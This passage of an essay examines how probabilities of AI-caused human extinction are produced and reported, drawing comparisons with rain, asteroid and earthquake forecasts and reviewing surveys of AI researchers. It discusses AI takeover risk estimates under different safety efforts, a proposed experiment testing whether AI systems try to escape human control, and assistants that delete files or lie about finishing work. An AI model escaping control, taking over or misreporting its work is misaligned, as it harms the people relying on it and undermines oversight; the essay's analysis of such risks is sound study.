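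ECMWF reports that its learned ensemble is more accurate than its physics-based one on many measures, with gains of up to 20%, though it works on a coarser grid (31 km against 9 km). In December 2025, NOAA introduced its own learned ensemble and a hybrid that combines it with the agency's physics-based runs. To build the learned ensemble, NOAA further trained a network from Google DeepMind and saved 31 slightly different versions as the ensemble's members. In early tests, the hybrid consistently beat both the learned and the physics-based ensemble, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025).

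Nobody can trace how the network calculates tomorrow's weather from today's, as they could with an equation. Meteorologists trust it because the events it forecasts happen about as often as it predicts. Even Stark, who is suspicious of models, agrees that for prediction alone, accuracy matters more than whether a model resembles the thing it predicts. So the lack of an agreed theory of AI catastrophe would not by itself rule out a model-based forecast. But a network can learn to forecast the weather only because it has decades of weather data, and there are no past extinctions from AI for a model to learn from.

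### Scoring the forecasts

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. Meteorologists usually call this reliability and check it with a reliability diagram. The horizontal axis shows the probability she stated, and the vertical axis shows how often it rained on the days when she stated it. If her calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. If she is overconfident, the line through the points is flatter than the diagonal. It rains on perhaps 25% of the days to which she gives 10%, and on only 75% of those to which she gives 90%.

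Each point on the diagram needs data from many days. If the true chance of rain is 30% on each of ten days that don't affect one another, exactly three will be wet only about 27% of the time. None or one will be wet about 15% of the time, which would make a perfect forecaster look bad. Over 1,000 such days, the share that are wet will nearly always be between 27% and 33%.

In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a way to grade a set of forecasts with one number. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Joyce's argument for coherence uses the same squared error.

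Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on three of them. Her calibration is perfect. The gap between forecast and outcome is 0.7 on each wet day and 0.3 on each dry one, so her score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09)/10 = 0.21. But if it rains on 30% of days in her town anyway, someone could say 30% every day without checking the weather and also score 0.21.

A more useful forecaster says 60% on five of the ten days and 0% on the other five, and all three wet days fall among the first five. She is perfectly calibrated too, since three out of five is 60%, but her score is (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36)/10 = 0.12. She scores better because she can tell days when rain is likely from days when it isn't, an ability that meteorologists call resolution. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how the parts fit together:

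Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration

Uncertainty depends only on the climate. If it rains on 30% of days, uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Resolution is the average squared distance between the overall 30% and the frequency of rain in each group of days that received the same forecast. The useful forecaster's groups have frequencies of 60% and 0%, both 0.3 away from the average, so her resolution is 0.09. Miscalibration is the average squared distance between each forecast and how often it rained on the days that received it, which is zero for her. Her score is therefore 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12, while the person who always says 30% has no resolution and scores 0.21.

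A forecaster can't expect to improve her Brier score by stating a probability she doesn't believe. If she thinks the chance is 30% but says 10% to sound more decisive, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25, which is worse than the 0.21 she would expect from saying 30%. Saying 50% to be cautious also gives 0.25.

Forecasts that are well calibrated a day ahead may be less so a week ahead. Between 2004 and 2006, The Weather Channel's rain probabilities were fairly well calibrated up to about three days ahead and less so beyond that, partly because the company avoided saying 50%. Anyone can find such faults by comparing published forecasts with rain records, and the company can use the same comparison to start correcting them.

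### When the percentages came from judgment

American forecasters gave percentages for rain long before they had ensembles. The 1984 review *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* traces efforts to quantify the uncertainty of weather forecasts back more than 75 years, and dates the National Weather Service's nationwide rain probabilities to 1965. The forecaster on duty studied the maps and the latest observations and settled on a figure. That figure was a credence in Ramsey's sense, and nobody could have rerun the procedure that produced it, because much of the procedure took place in the forecaster's head.

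Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed results from everyday forecasting and from experiments, and concluded that weather forecasters could state such probabilities reliably. If a forecaster's judgment can be well calibrated on rain, P(doom) can't be dismissed just because it is subjective.

Stark scornfully compares treating subjective probabilities as measurements to weighing an object by thinking hard about how heavy it is. He also quotes the statistician Lucien Le Cam, who imagined a shopkeeper assigning weights to his goods by lifting them in pairs and comparing them. Le Cam added that somebody could at least check the shopkeeper's weights on a scale, whereas the theory of personal probability isn't even meant to produce statements that an impartial observer could check. That may be a fair criticism of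 the theory, but it doesn't apply to the rain forecasters, who could check their forecasts against a rain gauge. A shopkeeper who weighed every item after guessing its weight would probably become rather good at guessing.

Daily feedback probably made these subjective numbers trustworthy. Forecasters made the same kind of judgment every working day, learned the outcome almost at once, and could see from the record if it rained on only 55% of the days they had given a 70% chance of rain. They also knew the local climate and how weather systems move, and by the early 1970s they were receiving statistical guidance from computers. *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973) describes experiments in four Weather Service offices, including one on how this kind of guidance affected forecasters' rain probabilities. Because forecasters had both relevant evidence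 and quick results, their success doesn't tell us how well they would have judged without either.

### An asteroid that might have hit

Astronomers have computed a probability for a single disaster that nobody had seen before. The asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 metres across, was discovered with a telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024. Automated warning systems soon found a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 and severely damage the area around the impact. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) records how the figure changed as astronomers made more observations. It rose to 2.3% and then, on 18 February 2025, to 3.1%, the highest that NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day and to 0.28% after the following night's observations. The International Asteroid Warning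 Network's *Final Notification* (2025) gave 0.004% on 24 February.

Such a rise and collapse is normal. Observations never fix an asteroid's orbit exactly, so there is a range of places where it could be on the date in question. The impact probability is roughly the share of that range that the Earth takes up. Suppose the range is a line a million kilometres long, with every position on it equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 km wide, so the probability is 1.3%. More observations shorten the line. As long as the Earth is still on it, the probability rises, reaching 3.1% when the line is 410,000 km long. If the line becomes so short that the Earth is no longer on it, the probability drops to zero.

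ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) notes that an asteroid's impact probability often rises before it falls to zero. This pattern is coherent because a likely small rise can balance an unlikely large fall. Suppose the probability is 1.27% and a night's observations will shorten the line by a tenth. There is a 90% chance that the Earth will still be on the line, which would raise the probability to 1.41%, and a 10% chance that it won't, which would drop the probability to zero. The weighted average is still 1.27%, so astronomers have no reason to raise their estimate in advance. The later fall from 3.1% also didn't show that the estimate had been a mistake. If astronomers gave 3.1% to a hundred asteroids and their method was sound, about 97 would miss.

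The asteroid's chance of hitting the Moon had also reached 4.3% by June 2025. Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 for a better look, but two of them obtained time on the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026. Strickland (2026), in *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*, reports that these observations put the asteroid's path about 22,900 km from the Moon. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, says the observations rule out an impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

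Astronomers have too few predicted impacts to test their calibration directly, but they can test their model of orbits. The same laws predict the positions of thousands of other asteroids, which a telescope can check on the next clear night. Separate teams using the model also get similar answers. At the peak, ESA estimated 2.8% and NASA 3.1%, while AI experts' estimates of doom differ by a factor of thousands. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, warn that the methods for asteroids don't carry over to AI, because an asteroid is a purely physical system, while the unknowns about AI include technological progress and how people govern it.

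### An earthquake within thirty years

Earthquakes are physical too, but forecasts of them have much weaker support. In *Major Quake Likely to Strike Between 2000 and 2030* (1999), the US Geological Survey (USGS) gave a 70% probability (0.7 ± 0.1) that at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or greater would hit the San Francisco Bay region before 2030. In *What is the Chance of an Earthquake?* (2009), the statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark point out that the estimate came from a mixture of geological maps, rules of thumb, expert opinion, simulations and several kinds of measurement. They conclude that the standard interpretations of probability can't be applied to it, and that both the 0.7 and the 0.1 are "shaky" despite the agency's careful work.

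A die has a one in six probability for each face because its faces are alike, but an earthquake fault has no such symmetry. A frequentist would have to repeat the thirty years many times and count how many contained a large earthquake. One could count the earthquakes of past centuries instead, but Stark argues in his 2022 paper that a past rate is not automatically a probability. Suppose you are in a group of 100 people, one of whom will die next year. Stark argues that this rate alone doesn't make your chance of dying 1%, just as having one person named Philip in the group wouldn't give you a 1% chance of being Philip. He thinks the rate gives a probability only if something like a lottery picks the person who dies, and he sees no evidence that faults work like lotteries.

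De Finetti would have had less trouble with the question of meaning, since a degree of belief doesn't require earthquakes to happen at random. Stark accepts that degrees of belief may work for personal decisions, such as what to bet one's own money on, but asks why anyone else should give them weight. This is a better objection than the one about meaning. Answering it requires evidence that the scientists' judgments and models are accurate, and there isn't much for large earthquakes.

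A few years later, the USGS revised the figure to 62%, the average of several earthquake models whose estimates ranged from 37% to 87%. That range is much wider than "± 0.1" suggests. The agency's thirty-year figure was 72% in 2014 and rose to 74.1% in September 2026, according to *A Bay Area Earthquake Drought Has Increased the Probability of a Quake* (Quarnstrom, 2026). *Odds of major earthquake striking San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026) attributes the latest increase to stress that has continued to build up without a major earthquake.

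So the USGS updates its forecast by a rule, but the rule depends on an assumption about faults. Quiet years make an earthquake in the next thirty years more likely if stress builds up until a fault slips, but they make no difference if earthquakes strike at random times. On the stress theory, a large earthquake would lower the probability of another on the same fault, so the USGS is unlike the researcher who would raise her number whatever happened.

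By October 2026 the 1999 forecast had a little over three years left, and no earthquake of the required size had struck the region. This counts only slightly against the forecast, because a 70% chance spread evenly over thirty years leaves about a one-in-three chance of reaching the 27th year without such an earthquake.

A forecast for Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas Fault, did worse. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there roughly every 22 years. LibreTexts' *Forecasts Instead of Predictions (The Parkfield Experiment)* describes how scientists in 1984 proposed a 95% chance of another by 1993. The earthquake came in 2004. Well-calibrated 95% forecasts should fail only once in twenty times, so this failure is more informative than 27 quiet years around San Francisco. But it is one case, and seismologists may wait decades for another.

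### Where AI extinction stands

Hubinger's figure, like the rain percentages of 1965, comes from a person's judgment, but he can't learn from a series of outcomes as the rain forecasters did. Researchers can score him on other questions, but that is a poor test of how he handles rare events. He also lacks a model like the astronomers' model of orbits, since the existing models of AI risk take guesses as inputs. Even the seismologists have more evidence, because large earthquakes have happened before and left traces in the ground.

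| Forecast | Repeated cases | Validated model | Quick feedback | Updating by a stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain tomorrow | Yes, every day | Yes | Yes, the next day | Yes, new measurements go into the next run |
| Impact of a known asteroid | Many orbits, very few impacts | Yes, for orbits | Yes, on the asteroid's position | Yes, new observations narrow the range of orbits |
| Large earthquake in one region within 30 years | Few | Only partly, and models disagree | No | Yes, but the rule depends on the model |
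| Human extinction from AI | None | No | No | Rarely, though a forecaster could adopt one |

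## Defining the outcome, the deadline and the conditions

A rain forecast specifies how much rain counts, where and by when, but "doom" has no such definition. Anyone who estimates its probability has to decide what would count, by when it would have to happen, and what to assume about people's efforts to prevent it. Changing any of these choices can double or halve the estimate, even if the person's beliefs about AI stay the same.

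### Outcomes inside one another

Extinction is the narrowest outcome that people call doom. Many people also count permanent disempowerment, and others define it by a death toll. Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the probability of extinction and of at least a tenth of humanity dying within a five-year period.

If AI kills everyone, it has also killed at least a tenth of humanity and caused an existential catastrophe. A coherent person therefore can't give extinction a higher probability than either of those wider outcomes. Suppose a researcher gives extinction 6% and permanent disempowerment with survivors another 9%, which brings existential catastrophe to 15%. She also gives 8% to AI killing at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone, so her probability that AI kills at least a tenth is 14%. All three figures come from the same opinion, and a newspaper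 could print any of them as her P(doom).

Neither of the two wider outcomes implies the other. AI systems could take control without killing anyone, and a war fought with AI weapons could kill a billion people and still leave the survivors in charge of their future.

A forecast of catastrophe "from AI" also needs to specify which causes count. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10. In the online forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, MichaelA could not work out which catastrophes Ord meant. An AI system that seizes power for its own ends clearly counts. It is less clear whether Ord included a system that faithfully serves a tyrant, one that makes a catastrophic mistake while trying to obey, or one that upsets the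 balance between nuclear powers as a side effect of its job. If he left these out and they add significantly to the risk, his total for AI should be higher than 1 in 10. Ord warns that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, but that warning doesn't clarify which catastrophes the estimate covers.

### What the deadline does

Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and Scott Alexander puts the chance of extinction before 2100 at 20%. Comparing them requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. The simplest is that the risk is the same every year for as long as humanity survives. A 10% risk per decade then means a yearly risk of 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. About 7.4 decades remain until 2100, so the chance of surviving until then is 0.9^7.4, or 46%, which leaves a 54% chance of extinction.

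Adding 10% for each decade would give 74%. That is too high because the risk in the 2080s, for example, applies only if people are still alive then.

| Estimate of extinction from AI | Per decade, at a constant yearly rate | By 2100, at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: over 10% within a decade | Over 10% | Over 54% |
| Hinton (December 2024): 10–20% within thirty years | 3.5–7% | 23–43% |
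| Alexander: 20% before 2100 | About 3% | 20% |

On this assumption Hubinger is much more pessimistic than Alexander, although his number looks smaller. The newspapers roughly tripled the yearly risk implied by his estimate when they kept the 10% but changed the deadline to 2030. A 10% risk over the decade comes to only about 3.4% by the start of 2030.

Hubinger would probably reject the constant rate. He worries about superintelligence, and someone with that worry may expect most of the danger to come when AI systems first overtake people. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence within the decade, and is sure that somebody will by 2100. She thinks it has a 20% chance of killing everyone soon after it appears, and that if it doesn't, the danger is over. Her probability of extinction is then 0.5 × 20% = 10% for this decade and 20% by 2100, whereas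 a constant rate of 10% per decade would give 54% by 2100.

A colleague who believes in the constant rate would also say "10% within a decade", but they would draw different conclusions from the next ten years. If superintelligence exists by 2036 and people are fine, she will think the danger has passed, while he will still give 10% to the following decade. If nobody has built it by then, her figure for 2100 will still be 20%, while his will have fallen from 54% to 49%. Listeners can't infer which view a speaker holds from the 10% alone. A speaker who ties the risk to one transition should therefore say so and state how likely she thinks the transition is before the deadline.

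### If nobody intervenes

The same researcher could truthfully say "20% if anyone builds superintelligence". This is a conditional probability, and a journalist who leaves out the condition reports double the researcher's estimate for the decade.

Conditions about how people respond to the danger can matter even more. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) considers several levels of effort to keep AI systems from taking over. At the highest level, strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work and slow, controlled AI development. At lower levels, a leading company uses a lead of a few months for safety work, or a small team inside a company does what it can with little support. At the lowest level, there is almost no dedicated effort. His estimates of the risk of takeover range from 7% with strong international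 cooperation to 75% with almost no effort.

Suppose two people accept both of those numbers and, for simplicity, ignore the cases in between. One gives international cooperation a 10% chance and the other gives it 80%. Their overall figures are 0.1 × 7% + 0.9 × 75% = 68% and 0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 75% = 21%. Although the first person sounds much more pessimistic about AI, they disagree only about how likely governments are to cooperate.

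People can also give the same overall figure but disagree about whether a treaty would help. A third person may think the risk is 21% whatever anybody does. Her overall figure matches the second person's, but she has no reason to support a treaty, while he thinks one would cut the risk by 68 percentage points. A legislator would want to know about that reduction, which the overall figure doesn't show.

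Yudkowsky made this complaint in a thread on X, which the LessWrong user Raemon reposted as *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. He wrote that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning a separate probability for each course of action, and that two people with the same number may have wildly different models of the world. He thinks the number mostly serves as "some sort of weird astrological sign". He would rather ask people for the minimum policy that is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

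Several commenters pointed out that this question also has problems. It is unclear whose policy is meant, and the question treats prevention as all or nothing, although a policy might cut the risk to 10% or to 1%. There may also be no policy that is both necessary and sufficient, because if either of two policies would be enough, neither is necessary. Still, you learn more about a person's view from an answer such as "nothing" or "a worldwide halt" than from "15%".

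*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares policies in roughly this way. Its summary finds an unacceptable risk in every scenario except one in which governments build an "off switch" for dangerous AI work and then halt that work. But the summary compares the scenarios by their risk of "catastrophic harm", while its conclusion about the default course of AI development is about human extinction, so readers can't tell how much each policy would reduce the risk of extinction.

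Raemon suggests giving at least two figures, one for if superintelligence is built soon with present techniques under present conditions, and one all things considered. A commenter objected that the first figure could greatly overstate the danger, because companies will build superintelligence with whatever techniques they have at the time, not with present ones.

"No safety effort" is an even less clear baseline, because companies want to sell AI systems that do what customers ask. A company will try to fix an assistant that deletes customers' files or lies about having finished a job, even if nobody there has ever thought about extinction. If that work counts as safety effort, a world without any is hard to imagine, because companies in it wouldn't care whether their products worked. If it doesn't count, the baseline already includes a good deal of work on control, and people disagree about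 how far that work would carry over to systems smarter than their makers. Greenblatt's lowest level is somewhat clearer because it excludes only *dedicated* effort. A condition that an outsider could check would be better still, such as "no government passes a law that limits the training of AI systems".

### Forecasts that change the outcome

An all-things-considered estimate has to allow for how people will react to the danger, including how they will react to the estimate itself. Suppose the risk is 12% if nobody publishes an estimate, and each percentage point in a published estimate leads people to take precautions that lower the risk by half a point. If a government's chief scientist publishes 12%, the risk falls to 6%, so her estimate is too high. If she anticipates this and publishes 6% instead, people take fewer precautions and the risk falls only to 9%, so her estimate is too low.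 Only an estimate of 8% is accurate once published, since 12 − 8/2 = 8.

Nobody knows how strongly people would react, and one researcher's post probably changes very little. Forecasts by powerful people have a larger effect, and they can also help make themselves true. If the head of an AI company announces that its rivals will never slow down, the rivals take this to mean that the company won't either, so they have less reason to try. A low estimate can also undermine itself if someone says 2% because she trusts humanity to be careful and her listeners conclude that they don't need to be.

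A warning that prevents a disaster will look mistaken later. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". Jonas thought it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly. He is right about warnings that people acted on. But a false alarm also ends with nothing happening, and the person who raised it can always claim that the warning prevented the disaster.

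Ord distinguishes two reasons why the expected damage from climate change has fallen. People cut their emissions below what they would have been, which lowered the risk. Scientists also found evidence that the temperature is less sensitive to emissions than they had feared, so part of the risk was never as large as it seemed. An alarmist deserves some credit only for the reduction that came from cutting emissions.

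Telling the two apart requires evidence other than survival. If an engineer warns that a dam will burst unless the owners replace its gates, and they do, an inspector can check the old gates for cracks. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be a sealed experiment to test whether systems built without a given safety measure try to escape human control. A warning in the form "20% unless governments do X" at least shows what to examine.

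### An audience at Harvard

A survey can remove the effect of people's reactions by telling respondents to assume that nobody will react. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) did roughly this at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them filled in the same anonymous survey before and after.

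The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The wording came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Kestin and Soares added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Respondents chose one of seven probability ranges, such as 40–60%.

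The median answer rose from the 40–60% range before the event to the 60–80% range afterwards. Kestin and Soares report this as a rise from 50% to 70%, using the middle of each range. That exaggerates the change, because the midpoints of these ranges are 20 points apart. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their answers, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their answers and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their answers and 2 lowered them, but 10 people are too few to show much.

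The AI researchers' median answer to the original question was 5%, and their mean was 16.2%. Kestin and Soares warn against comparing the two groups directly, so the gap doesn't show that the Harvard audience was ten times as worried as the people who build AI. The Harvard respondents had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and they picked from ranges while the researchers typed in numbers. The surveys were also more than two years apart, and AI progressed rapidly in that time. The researchers may be biased too, since people who expect AI to be disastrous may avoid the career. The word "unimpeded" may also have pushed the Harvard answers up.

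The study can't show how much that word mattered, because so much else differed. It probably wasn't the whole explanation. Someone who answered 5% to the researchers' question and 50% to the Harvard one would have to put the chance of companies going largely unimpeded at 10% or less, because 10% × 50% is already 5%. Few people who followed AI policy in 2023 can have been at least 90% sure that somebody would intervene. A later survey could settle this by giving the added instruction to a random half of its respondents.

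The Harvard wording is better than most in that it specifies who is not intervening, while leaving companies free to do any safety work they like. But it has no deadline, so respondents thinking of the next ten years and the next thousand could choose the same answer. A headline of "a 70% chance of extinction" would also be wrong, because it leaves out both disempowerment and the assumption of no intervention.

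### Rewriting a vague estimate

In 2023, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who then ran the Alignment Research Center, said on a podcast that there was perhaps a "50/50 chance of doom shortly after" the arrival of AI systems at "human level". TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reported this under a headline that attributed a 50% chance of doom to him but didn't mention human-level systems.

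In the same interview he put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead at 10–20%. Perhaps "doom" covered a good deal more than such a takeover. Or perhaps he meant nearly the same thing by both, and doubted that anyone would build human-level AI at all. Christiano has since published separate figures for takeover, for mass death and for other ways of ruining the future, which suggests that he meant "doom" broadly. His 50% therefore can't serve as an answer to a question about extinction, and he would have to think again. To be clear to two strangers, that question has to replace "doom", "shortly after" and "human level" with things both would recognise, and say what to assume about safety measures:

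> Suppose that before 2050 AI systems become able to do at least 95% of the jobs that people in 2026 do entirely on a computer, as well as an experienced worker and at lower cost. Given the safety measures you expect companies and governments to take, what is the probability that, within ten years of the first day this is true, every human being is dead because of something AI systems did, whether or not people ordered it?

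## Asking AI researchers and combining their answers

Most of the extinction probabilities that newspapers print come from people who volunteered them, such as Hubinger, Hinton and Yampolskiy, and nobody can tell from their figures what AI researchers in general think. AI Impacts tried to find out by asking large numbers of researchers much the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### The surveys of 2023 and 2024

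*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) describes the survey of October 2023. The survey team started with about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues for AI research, five conferences and a journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's views on extinction wouldn't affect whether they took part. A small trial had shown that payment raised the response rate, so the team offered everyone $50 for about 15 minutes' work.

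Each respondent saw one of three questions about extinction, picked at random. The general version asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Kestin and Soares later adapted this wording for their Harvard audience. A second version added "within the next 100 years" to the general wording, and a third specified the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

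| Wording | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| General, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

For the general wording, the mean is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates from the same data that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A newspaper that reports "5%" is giving the median of answers that vary widely.

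AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general wording was now 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three wordings, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

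### Round numbers and suggestive wordings

The median for the general wording doubled between the two surveys, from 5% to 10%, but this may come mostly from people's habit of answering in round numbers rather than from a large change of opinion. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, gives a sign of this habit in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. When the 2023 answers are ordered from lowest to highest, the one 45% of the way along is the same as the median, 5%.

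If few respondents choose a number between 5% and 10%, the median stays at 5% until half of them give at least 10%, then jumps to 10%. On the general wording of the question, the share giving at least 10% was somewhere between 41% and 50% in 2023 and had reached half by the end of 2024. The median could have doubled because a few percent of respondents moved from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

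The wording that names a cause received higher answers than the more general wording (a mean of 19.4% against 16.2%), even though it covers only some of the catastrophes that AI could cause and so should have received lower ones. Respondents were assigned a wording at random, and chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a hundred such surveys. The 2022 survey, with far fewer respondents, had a similar gap.

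Each respondent saw only one version, so the contradiction is between the two groups' answers. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this kind of mistake in 1983 and called it the conjunction fallacy. A story with an extra detail can seem more probable than the same story without it, because the detail makes the story easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have misread the question and assumed that people would be unable to control AI, without allowing for the chance that they could.

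The number of options in a question also seems to affect the answers. Every respondent divided 100% among five kinds of long-run outcome, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. On average, they gave the extremely bad outcome 9%. When researchers from the same pool considered extinction or disempowerment by itself, the average was 16.2%. If anything, the first average should have been higher, because that question assumed very capable AI and covered every outcome as bad as extinction. The two averages could be consistent if respondents expected much of the danger to come from less capable AI, but more probably people give each outcome a lower probability when they have to divide 100% among five.

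Dates are even more sensitive to wording. Grace and colleagues report a combined 2023 forecast of a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about all occupations instead of all tasks, the date was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. In the 2024 survey the dates were still 56 years apart. Half the respondents also named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability of being reached, while the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. People who named years expected machines to reach human level at all tasks in 17 years, and people who gave probabilities expected it in 34.

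In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues published an experiment on college graduates that changed estimates of extinction far more than any of this. According to AI Impacts, one group first read the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave its answers in the form "1 in X". Its estimates of the risk from AI were lower by almost a factor of a million, enough to turn 1 in 20 into something like 1 in 20 million.

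Grace doubts that the researchers' 5% really stands for a tiny number of this kind. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.0001%, but feels obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1, not 5. People who have thought a lot about advanced AI have presumably seen comparisons with lightning and plane crashes, and their answers are no lower than other people's. As far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once.

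Her first argument works against rounding, but rounding may not be the problem. A respondent might think only that extinction is "very unlikely" and then look for a number to match. That number might be 5 on a scale from 0 to 100, or one in ten million after reading about lightning. Neither figure would guide the person's choices, as a credence should. Experimenters could test for this with the imaginary urn that holds one black ball among 1,000. They also changed two things at once, adding the lightning comparison and the "1 in X" format, so we can't tell which was responsible for the graduates' answers.

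### Who answers and who gets asked

About 85% of the researchers with working addresses did not take the 2023 survey, and their answers are unknown. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that many researchers who aren't worried about AI never opened the survey. If half of the nonrespondents would have answered 1% and the other half would have answered as the respondents did, the mean for the general wording would fall from 16.2% to just under 10%.

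The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller saw this problem when they ran an earlier survey for a book that Bostrom published in 2014. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025) reprints their letter to the 100 most cited people in the field. In it, they wrote that the answers would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", and they urged people to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided.

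A survey sent to 18,000 people can't get replies from nearly all of them. A 15% response rate is not unusual for a survey of this size, and AI Impacts mentions a similar survey of AI researchers that got 4%. But the results can still be biased, depending on why people didn't respond.

Grace argues that few people can have decided whether to take part because of their views on extinction. The invitation didn't mention risk, and extinction first came up on the third page of questions. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, so few can have left when extinction came up. She also looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

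The result for people who had thought little about the subject deals with the suspicion that worried activists produced the 5%, but not with the commenter's unworried researchers, who may also have thought little about it. For them Grace has to rely on the vagueness of the invitation. This is a fairly good answer, because most recipients can't have known what they were declining, but it is incomplete, because the invitation named some of the organisers and linked to earlier, well-publicised surveys. In 2024 the team gave people who declined a way to explain why. Only 12 did, and 2 of them said that, among other things, they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

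Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare 369 people who responded in 2023 with 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average, women 66%, and people with at least 1,000 citations 69%. Among those who responded, researchers in industry and academia gave the same median answer, so the shortage of industry researchers probably didn't distort the result much.

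According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. These researchers, who include Hubinger, work with the most capable systems.

Interviews can reach such people, but the choice of whom to interview can determine the result. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives two of their estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges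 that it approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews are useful for learning why these twelve people are worried, but they can't show how common the worry is among their colleagues.

People who think AI will never amount to much are unlikely to spend years writing papers about it, so a survey that invites only AI authors leaves out many people who would put the probability of extinction close to zero. Nobody has measured whether this outweighs the opposite bias, from pessimists who avoid the field. The respondents were not mostly alarmists, though. About 55% of those asked this question in 2023 said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research.

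Publishing in AI also doesn't make someone an expert on whether AI will kill everyone. *Thousands of AI Authors* warns that its respondents are not known to have unusual skill at forecasting. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Many people who know those ideas well learned them because they were already worried about AI, so surveying only them could skew the estimates upward.

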